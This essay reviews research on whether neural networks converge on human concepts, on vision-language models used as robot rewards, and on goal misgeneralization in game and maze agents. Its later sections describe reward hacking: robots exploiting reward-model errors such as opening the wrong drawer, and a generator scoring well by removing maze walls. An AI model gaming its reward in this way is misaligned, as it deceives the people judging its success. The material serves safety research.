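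Huh and colleagues measured agreement between vision and language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours on average. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the agreement was well above chance but far from complete.

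### How much of the convergence is real

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that measures comparing the whole arrangement of items give positive scores even to unrelated representations, and that these scores rise with the number of values in each representation. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

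Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recomputing the best match many times. This shows what score chance alone produces. If τ is a threshold that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, a raw score *s* above it becomes

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

and any lower score becomes zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 falls to 0.2.

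Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 when a standard measure of the whole arrangement was used. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by nearest neighbours. More capable models therefore agree more on which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they agree on the distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. The image classifiers in the odd-one-out test showed a similar pattern, matching people well on category boundaries but poorly on how the categories relate.

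Philosophers have objected to inferring a shared picture of reality from similar representations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but argues that the probability distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance cannot determine what a representation is about, which is known as the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state responds to both ripe fruit and red wax fruit. The state could stand for "ripe fruit", making its response to the wax fruit an error, or for "red and round", making both responses correct. Two networks with this state would agree perfectly in either case, so networks that agree may share a proxy rather than the human concept.

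### What vision models have in common

An overall similarity score doesn't show which properties the networks share. To identify them, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke the representations of 162 vision models into parts that people could inspect. They showed each model 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of the 1,854 objects in THINGS, and computed how similar every pair of photographs was in the model's next-to-last layer.

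They then approximated each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, and the weights of two photographs combine into a similarity as the numbers do in the human map built from THINGS. A dimension with high weights for dogs, cats and horses and almost none for anything else would represent the concept "animal".

To check whether a dimension with weights *w* recurs in another model as a dimension with weights *v*, Mahner and colleagues used the squared cosine,

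(Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ)² / (Σ *w*ᵢ² · Σ *v*ᵢ²),

which is 1 if the weights are proportional and 0 if no photograph has weight on both. Suppose one model's dimension gives a dog, a cat and a cup the weights 3, 1 and 0, and the other model's gives them 2, 0 and 1. The squared cosine is then 36/50, or 0.72. An algorithm matched the 50 dimensions of each model one-to-one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average score across the other 161 models, after a correction for chance.

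The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Even independent runs on the same model had a median score of only 0.84, so the best dimensions reached about 64% of what was achievable. The scores varied continuously, with no natural cut-off between shared and unshared dimensions. In 80% of models, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter and at least one in the bottom quarter.

The dimensions that recurred most were also the easiest for people to understand. Online raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no recognisable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by an object or concept, sometimes with a shared appearance. Weights on the most universal dimensions varied mainly between object categories, while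 weights on the least universal ones varied mainly within categories, with features such as texture, viewpoint or colour.

These findings support the idea that networks converge on concepts people also have. The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted human odd-one-out choices (correlation 0.76). When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more and a less universal half, the more universal half predicted 42% of choices and the other half 37%. Guessing would get 33% right, and people agree with each other about two thirds of the time, so the more universal half closed only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and human agreement. Conversely, retraining models towards human similarity judgments raised universality in eight of nine models.

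A model's universality was almost unrelated to its number of parameters or its accuracy on ImageNet, although Huh and colleagues had found that vision models able to solve more tasks were more alike. The two studies measured agreement differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. Variety in training seems to matter more than size. Networks trained on a single visual task, such as removing noise from images, had unusually low universality, as did a network trained only on faces. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that having to solve many tasks leaves networks less room to differ.

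On average, dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to that model's similarities as the universal dimensions did. A reward learned from the model's representation could therefore depend on a distinction that few other models make and that people can't interpret.

The study's models and images also favoured human concepts. Mahner and colleagues point out that people built these models for tasks they find useful, and that the photographs show everyday objects. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often aim for human-like performance, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Convergence under these conditions is weaker evidence about what a network would learn from radar signals or molecular structures.

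### What makes language models' concepts human-like

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human concepts without further help. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 models with openly available weights. They chose 128 objects from THINGS, such as "lion" and "banjo", and asked each model 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used the answers to build a map of the objects for each model. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each map to fit the human map as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

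Larger models and models trained on more data were closer to people, as the convergence hypotheses predict. But when the researchers considered all the factors together, neither size nor the amount of data had a significant independent effect. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. In this stage, developers show the model how people want it to respond, so the result suggests that much of the agreement comes from human guidance.

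Another possible explanation is that models without instruction tuning are simply worse at answering questions. Studdiford and colleagues inferred each map from a model's answers, so they cannot fully separate a change in concepts from a change in the ability to express them. They also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

More capable models did not always match people more closely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, scored 90.9 on the reasoning benchmark BigBenchHard, yet some open models with much lower scores matched people better. Agreement also depended on the subject, with models matching people less well on animals and food than on furniture and containers. Someone choosing a model for a fruit-picking robot could easily miss this by looking only at the overall score.

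Two systems can agree closely on average and still differ on the one feature a task depends on. Suppose a person and a robot each compare fruit using ten independent, equally weighted features. They share nine, but the person's tenth is softness and the robot's is how the fruit reflects infrared light. Across random pairs of fruit, their similarity scores will have a correlation of 0.9. But if ripeness depends only on softness, the robot can only guess which fruit is ripe. The correlation would be just as high if the person's tenth feature were irrelevant to the task, such as stalk length.

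### Concept frustration

A missing concept can also make the concepts a person has seem to contradict each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But if the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink at once, and the traveller cannot make sense of this without a concept of depth.

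The geometry is easy to work out. Let the Earth have radius 1, let *d* be the traveller's depth, and let θ be the angle from the North Pole in radians. Measured along the sphere at the traveller's depth, the distances are

*C*₁ = (1 − *d*)θ and *C*₂ = (1 − *d*)(π − θ).

At any fixed depth, the two distances add up to π(1 − *d*), so one can grow only if the other shrinks. A greater depth reduces both. The two distances are therefore enough to calculate the depth, since *d* = 1 − (*C*₁ + *C*₂)/π. The traveller misses this by assuming that the total never changes.

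Parisini and colleagues turn this into a test of signs. Let *Z*₁₂ be the similarity between two known concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the similarities of each to a third, unnamed concept. The three are frustrated if

sign(*Z*₁₂) ≠ sign(*S*₁ × *S*₂).

For the traveller, the two distances oppose each other, so *Z*₁₂ is negative. Both also oppose depth, so *S*₁ and *S*₂ are negative and their product is positive. Because *Z*₁₂ and this product have different signs, the known concepts relate to each other in one way directly and in the opposite way through depth. The term "frustrated" comes from physics, where it describes a magnet whose atoms cannot satisfy all their pairwise interactions at once.

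To look for frustration in a trained model, the researchers need directions in its representation for both known and unnamed concepts. For the known ones, they train a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates a set of named concepts and then answers using only those estimates. For the unnamed ones, they take candidates from a sparse autoencoder. The frustration score of a pair of known concepts is the largest absolute value of *S*₁ × *S*₂ among the candidates that violate the sign rule, or zero if none does.

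The result depends on how one measures similarity. The usual Euclidean measure compares directions without regard to the task. Parisini and colleagues instead trained an ordinary classifier on the task and calculated which small changes in the representation would most affect its prediction. Directions that influence the prediction then count for more. If *g* is the gradient of the classifier's output before it becomes a probability *p*, the weighting matrix *F* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)*gg*ᵀ over inputs near the decision boundary. The similarity of directions *u* and *v* is

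*u*ᵀ*Fv* / √(*u*ᵀ*Fu* · *v*ᵀ*Fv*).

They tested both measures on a simulated treasure hunt, in which a model receives a signal encoding a location and must determine whether that location is within a given distance of a reference point. Depth shortens both polar distances in the round world but leaves them unchanged in the flat one, so the flat world should produce no conflict. Over 50 simulations of each geometry, the task-weighted frustration score was significantly higher in the round world (*p* = 0.0054). The Euclidean score did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.118), though a larger experiment might still find a difference.

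The researchers then used real data, where they knew a relevant third concept and could leave it out on purpose. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both increase with emotional intensity. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together, but a solid wing pattern is more common with white upperparts and less common with a gull-like shape. In each task, one model learned only the first two concepts and another learned all three.

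By the task-weighted measure, frustration between the first two concepts was lower when the model had also learned the third (*p* = 0.0488 in both tasks). The Euclidean measure showed no difference. This is modest evidence, because the *p*-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from ten rounds of cross-validation, which reuse much of the same training data. The researchers also chose examples in which they already knew what was missing. In practice, somebody would have to work out what an unnamed direction means.

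### What a missing concept does to a rule

Suppose the traveller has a rule to turn back if the North Pole is less than 1 unit away. At the equator, the distance is π/2, or about 1.57, on the surface and about 0.79 at a depth of 0.5. Under the rule, the traveller would have to turn back at that depth after only going straight down. If the rule's author wanted to keep the traveller out of the Arctic, this is the wrong result, even though the rule correctly measures a concept the author understands.

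Parisini and colleagues derived how accurate a rule can be if it uses only the known concepts, assuming that all the concepts follow a normal distribution and combine linearly. A version with one known and one missing concept shows the main effect. Suppose that a fruit counts as ripe if the sum of its redness and softness is above zero, with both measured relative to their averages. Redness has a variance of 1. Softness equals *c* times redness plus an independent part that also has a variance of 1. The best rule based on redness alone is then correct in a share

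½ + (1/π) arctan |1 + *c*|

of cases. If redder fruit tends to be softer, with *c* = 0.5, the rule is right 81% of the time. If the two are unrelated, it is right 75% of the time, and if redder fruit tends to be harder, with *c* = −0.5, only 65%. When *c* is below −1, the best rule is to pick the less red fruit. How well a rule works therefore depends on a relationship that its author may not know about, and which could change from one orchard to another.

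In 600 artificial datasets, models restricted to the known concepts were significantly less accurate when the missing concepts opposed the pattern among the known ones. An unrestricted classifier did equally well whether the missing concepts opposed or reinforced this pattern, so the task itself was no harder. The restricted models also estimated the known concepts less accurately and distorted the relationships between them. Leaving a concept out of a rule can therefore also affect how well a system measures the concepts the rule names. Parisini and colleagues caution that relationships in real representations may be more complex than their linear model allows.

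### New words for machine concepts

If a model uses a distinction that people have no word for, people can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should create new words both for human concepts they want to teach machines and for machine concepts they need to learn. A useful word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey precise information. Such words could also help a reporter that has to translate an AI system's model of the world for people.

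Language models represent each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. To teach a model a new word, researchers add a new embedding and adjust it using examples of the concept, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For example, they might collect very short answers and train the new word until the model gives similarly short answers when a prompt uses it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used one new word to control the length of a model's answers and another to make them more varied. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, extended the method to flattery, incorrect answers and more complex concepts, and trained several words together.

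They also asked models to explain the new words in English. They tested an explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes a case in which the researchers trained a word on terse, single-sentence answers and asked Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". The synonym worked, although it had looked like a mistake. When they asked the model for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, it replied with little more than a few ingredients and an instruction to repeat. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse style. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave an unusually short recipe when asked for a "lack" answer.

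Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see no connection between them but they have similar effects on a model. These synonyms show that a model can respond to an ordinary English word in a way its users would not expect. The models' longer explanations can mislead too. One defined the word for incorrect answers as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. But a wrong answer can be complete and coherent, so this definition would not help a person recognise the most convincing mistakes.

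A new word is also only as precise as the examples it was learned from. If every example of "ripe" is both red and soft, the embedding could represent either property, just as the robot could learn either rule from the original training set. Hewitt adds that researchers don't yet know when models can describe what they have learned, and that models may do this less well for concepts less closely tied to particular words.

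The method is easiest to use when people already have examples of the concept they want to name. Finding a machine concept that nobody has noticed is harder. Measures of concept frustration might help identify an unnamed direction that conflicts with known concepts. Researchers could then collect inputs that score high or low on that direction, use them to train a new word, and test whether people can learn to use it correctly.

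## Rewarding a robot by how well its camera image matches a sentence

Invented words are one way to connect human language to a model's concepts. A more direct way is to have a vision-language model, trained on images together with text, score how well a robot's camera image matches an ordinary sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The score is the reward, so nobody has to write a formula for kneeling or rate thousands of attempts by hand. But the robot learns to do whatever the model scores highly as kneeling, whether or not a person would call it that.

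### Similarity as a reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simple version of this idea with CLIP. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for sentences, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. Contrastive training makes the lists for an image and its own caption point in similar directions. Let *x* be the list for the camera image and *g* the list for the goal sentence, each scaled to length 1. The reward is their cosine similarity,

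*R* = *x* · *g*,

the same sum of products that gives similarities in the odd-one-out test. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's behaviour to earn more of this reward.

If the lists had only three numbers, every image and sentence would be a point on a globe. With the goal sentence at the north pole, an image's reward would depend only on its latitude, so images at the same latitude would earn the same reward, however different they were. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers or more, so images can differ in many more ways and still earn the same reward.

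Part of any match is irrelevant to the goal, since every picture of the robot fits the words "a humanoid robot" to some degree. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tried a correction that uses a second, baseline sentence describing the scene without the goal, in this case just "a humanoid robot". If *b* is the list for the baseline and *p* is the point closest to *x* on the straight line through *b* and *g*, the corrected reward is

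1 − ½ ‖α*p* + (1 − α)*x* − *g*‖².

The reward is the ordinary cosine similarity when α = 0 and depends only on the image's position along the line from baseline to goal when α = 1. Most values in between worked better than either extreme. The correction brought the reward for kneeling closer to human labels, especially with smaller models, but the main experiments did not use it.

In those experiments, a simulated humanoid robot tried to learn eight poses from one sentence each. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded 64% of the time at putting its hands on its hips, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP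 could not distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing. The robot's rounded feet may have made standing on one leg impossible.

The reward also depended on details unrelated to kneeling. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Training failed completely with three smaller CLIP models and succeeded every time with the largest, although the reward's agreement with human labels improved only gradually with model size. Rocamonde and colleagues expected more capable models to overcome most of the failures they saw. They left open whether such rewards would still work when an agent searches hard for high scores, and advised users to monitor trained agents independently.

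### How accurate newer reward models are

Newer vision-language models can watch a video of a whole attempt and rate it. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) gave 22 of them 2,831 videos of real robots, each with an instruction, and asked for a progress score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They compared the answers with scores that people had checked. RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained for this purpose, was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 points. The average error was 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.85 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 1.61 for the worst model. Stronger general models have appeared since. Accuracy also varied widely between collections of videos. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one and 1.37 on another.

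Most public robot videos show successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them can learn to give high scores without checking whether the video matches the instruction. Lee and colleagues created failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot counts as a complete failure if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model, RoboReward 4B, rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

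They then trained a real robot arm with three different sources of reward and tested it 20 times on each task.

| Source of reward | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A robot can therefore learn to do much of what a sentence describes by training on a learned reward, and here it learned better with the more accurate reward model.

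A reward model should also give the same score when only the wording of the instruction changes. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 robot videos and 21,673 paraphrases. In one example, the same video got opposite scores for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The researchers counted a contradiction when a video received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5). When the paraphrases described the end state instead of the action, or the reverse, this happened for 61% of videos with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two RoboReward models did better, at 9% and 11%. When each model had to choose the best of 20 attempts, models with more contradictions tended to choose worse attempts.

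### What agents learn to exploit

A reward model's systematic mistakes are more harmful than random ones, which mostly slow learning, because an agent can learn to cause systematic mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's labels of success or failure. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often labeled an attempt a success as soon as the robot had picked up the nut.

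Gumbsch and colleagues reduced such errors by using a few demonstrations to improve the instruction before training. A second model proposed new wordings, and the search kept a wording if it raised

TNR + 0.01 × TPR,

where TNR is the share of unfinished attempts that the reward model correctly scored as failures, and TPR is the share of finished ones that it correctly scored as successes. The researchers gave successes a low weight because false successes do more damage in training than missed ones. But an instruction that always leads to the answer "failure" then scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so they repeated the search from different starting points to avoid settling on one. The improved instructions helped robots learn in simulation, and also helped a real one learn to put a lid on a pot.

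Reward models can also respond to the style of a movement. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video generator to produce videos of correctly solved mazes. A vision-language model judging the videos gave high scores to wrong solutions with smooth, purposeful-looking motion. A reward that measured the path directly needed an extra check, because the generator could otherwise score well by removing the maze's walls.

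The failure with the nut is easy to notice because the robot never finishes the task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that a rising success rate hides. Their simulated robot had to open a middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one instead. They trained it further with two learned reward models, RoboReward 8B and the similar Robometer, and separately with the simulator's own record of whether it had completed the task. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the robot succeeded and the percentage in which it opened the wrong drawer.

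| Reward | Succeeded | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before further training) | 17 | 14 |
| Robometer | 27 | 25 |
| RoboReward 8B | 23 | 26 |
| Simulator's record | 31 | 16 |

Judged by success rate alone, the learned rewards appeared to work. The problem carried over to a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10% after training with the simulator's record and 8% before either kind of training.

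Robometer also did well on a standard accuracy test, in which a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But successes outscored wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Because these were only 17% of all failures, they lowered the overall figure only from about 91% to 85%. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. It evidently responded to a drawer opening but not to which drawer the sentence named.

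Training amplified this error because of how rewards reshape behaviour. Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for departing from the starting policy. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by

exp(*r*/β),

where *r* is the attempt's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than a real success. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the remaining failures averaged only about 0.18. If every attempt earned exactly the average for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of the other failures.

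Luo and colleagues applied this reasoning to another task, in which a robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The robot chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. They predicted that Robometer would amplify the error in only one of three arrangements, the one where the decoy stood in the position Robometer scored higher. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

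### Why a high score need not mean that the sentence is true

A learned reward can't distinguish between things the network represents identically, so a reward for opening the middle drawer also rewards anything the network represents the same way. Cosine similarity reduces the whole representation to a single number, so even images that the network represents differently can get the same reward.

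The metamers that Feather and colleagues built from random noise show how far such a set can extend beyond human categories. They kept the network's weights fixed and repeatedly made small changes to the input, calculated to bring the network's state at a chosen stage closer to its state for the original image or sound. They accepted a result only if the two states matched much more closely than those for random pairs of natural inputs, and if the network gave the result the same label as the original.

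People then sorted the images into 16 categories or identified a spoken word from a list of 793. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the originals and were easy to recognise, but many from late stages looked or sounded like noise.

Networks still had the problem when they were trained without labels, on larger datasets, or on images designed to make them rely less on texture. Adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial inputs and teach the network to label them correctly, made metamers more recognisable, though still less so than natural images. An adversarial input is in a sense the reverse of a metamer, because it contains a small change, usually imperceptible to people, that alters a network's answer. Training with random changes of the same size did not have the same benefit. Reducing aliasing, the distortion that arises when a network samples its input too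 coarsely, helped at intermediate stages but made little difference at the last ones.

However, resistance to adversarial inputs does not guarantee human-like categories. Among a large set of adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. But *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning brought the similarity scores of CLIP, the type of encoder Rocamonde and colleagues used, closer to human judgments and made them harder to manipulate. Such encoders may provide better rewards, although these experiments tested judgments about images and did not involve robots.

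Later work has also measured which images people treat as equivalent. The method in *MAME* alters a photograph along directions taken from an adversarially trained network and uses a person's answers to find the point where the change becomes noticeable. People were less sensitive to changes in texture statistics from the network's early stages than from its late ones, which suggests that the network matches human vision less well in early processing. Feather and colleagues found the worst match at the late stages, but they tested whether people could still name the object or word.

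In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked in a scene and generated a new version from those places and a blurred view of the rest. They then showed one of the two versions for a fifth of a second. A match in high-level content best predicted when people mistook the generated scene for the original. People therefore also have metamers, different images that they treat as the same. These tend to have similar meanings, whereas a network's metamers may be meaningless to a person.

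Noise-like metamers hardly ever appear among ordinary images, but optimisation can find rare errors because it searches for high scores. If one attempt in 10,000 earns a high score by mistake, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of including none of these errors. An agent that makes 100,000 attempts will come across about ten, and training can then make them more common.

What the agent controls limits how far this search can go. The metamer procedure can change every pixel and calculate which changes will help. A robot can only move its body and the objects around it, so it cannot turn its camera image into arbitrary noise. The robots in these studies exploited more ordinary errors, and the wrong drawer was already a common failure before training. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* also cautions that an experiment produces only a small sample of a model's metamers, and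 that the method used can strongly influence the result. The noise images show how much a network's state leaves undetermined, but not how likely an agent is to find a way to exploit this.

### Whether larger models, several views or gentler training would be enough

Larger models clearly did better on the kneeling task, but later evidence that size helps is weaker. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 mini was more accurate than GPT-5, and RoboReward 4B came fourth out of 22. Jeung and colleagues found that larger versions of two open model families tended to give more contradictory scores across paraphrases. Letting models reason before answering made GPT-5.1 more consistent but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent. Training on scored robot videos seems to matter more than size, but it did not prevent the drawer error. Retraining on human similarity judgments might help with some mistakes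 but not that one, because knowing which objects are alike would not help a model identify the middle drawer.

Extra cameras help when one view hides the relevant difference. In the drawer task, however, the images already showed the robot opening the wrong drawer, and this raised the score.

Combining several models helps if they make different mistakes. Feather and colleagues found that other networks usually failed to recognise a network's late-stage metamers too, so a second network would often detect them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* generated inputs that matched several networks at once. The late-stage metamers were recognisable when they matched four convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters, but not when they matched four transformers, which compare all parts of an image with each other. The study measured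 recognisability with image classifiers, not people. In the drawer task, adding RoboReward 8B to Robometer would probably have helped little, because RoboReward 8B gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score of 0.95. Averaging over paraphrases reduced but did not eliminate the contradictions that Jeung and colleagues found.

Gentler optimisation limits how far an agent can move towards unusual inputs, but it does not remove errors that already occur and score above average. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, wrong-drawer failures kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point, so gentler training only delayed them. It can still prevent a drop in the success rate. In a variant where the robot chose among 24 fixed options, strong optimisation led it to concentrate on the highest-scoring ones, which mostly opened the wrong drawer, and it succeeded less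 often.

Changing the reward worked better. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer no longer raised the score, because the new images showed it unmoved. With this reward, the robot succeeded in 31% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16%, almost the same as with the simulator's record. The method needs a simulator, and someone has to specify which object the sentence refers to because the reward model did not connect "middle" to the right drawer.

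The researchers also propose a check before training. Developers run the starting policy repeatedly, label the outcomes, and reject the reward if wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. The check was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, though in two of them they applied it only after training. It takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But someone has to know which failures to look for, and those failures have to occur before training starts, so the check would miss an exploit that the robot discovered only later.

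## Maze agents: which feature of a trained goal carries over

The drawer-opening robots went wrong because their reward models scored some failures too highly. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the training reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue a proxy for the intended goal. Games and mazes are useful for studying this because researchers can separate the goal from the proxy after training and see which one the agent follows.

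### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end.

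An agent that ignores coins will still get some of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent's network had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward, and the two had learned different proxies. The critic's estimate was highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, so it had learned something like "be at the wall". The actor had learned something like "move right". When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through on all 114 occasions when it got that far.

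Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour rather than shape.

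### Colour as the agent receives it

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this maze and found that "colour" did not quite describe the feature that carried over. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. A yellow line appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find it using either one.

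When the researchers offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some agents had learned to find the goal through the green channel, where both objects show up, and others through the red channel, where a pure green line doesn't. A person might instead conclude that some agents cared about shape and others about colour. In mazes with a black background, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, which suggests that the channel is not the whole explanation.

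Which channel an agent used depended largely on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Agents that differed only in their seed developed different preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who tested only a few agents could easily miss one like this.

### Testing colour and shape systematically

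*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared many colours, shapes and training histories. The agents moved through 8×8 mazes in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. An agent received the maze as a 128×128-pixel image and had up to 200 moves to reach an object of one colour and one shape, such as a red cross. It gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. The maze changed every time but the object's colour and shape didn't, so training didn't show which of the two mattered.

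The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy further on a different red or black object. They used no blue goals in this second stage because red and blue each occupy one channel, so blue would mostly have repeated the results for red. This gave 108 agents for the first analysis. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, a second object that didn't affect the reward, in at least some of their mazes, for a total of 298.

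Each test maze held two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, and every agent played 100 mazes with each pair. In this study, an agent "prefers" one object in a pair if it reaches that object first more often than the other.

Nothing in training required these preferences to be consistent, so the researchers checked whether they were. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object *A* over object *B* with probability

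1 / (1 + exp(−(score of *A* − score of *B*))).

If *A* scores 1 point more than *B*, and *B* 1 point more than *C*, the agent should choose *A* over *B* 73% of the time and *A* over *C* 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near ties, the agent preferred the higher-scoring object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. An agent trained only to reach one object therefore has a fairly consistent ranking of objects it has never encountered.

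Shape usually carried over more strongly than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest. The maze walls were also black, so colour was a poor guide to a black goal's location.

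Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to a known tendency of convolutional networks. But the agents that chose the yellow gem also had convolutional networks, so network type cannot be the whole explanation. How the objects appear in pixels probably matters too. In the earlier maze, shrinking the image made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The preference for the gem persisted when Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this difference, so visibility cannot fully explain it either.

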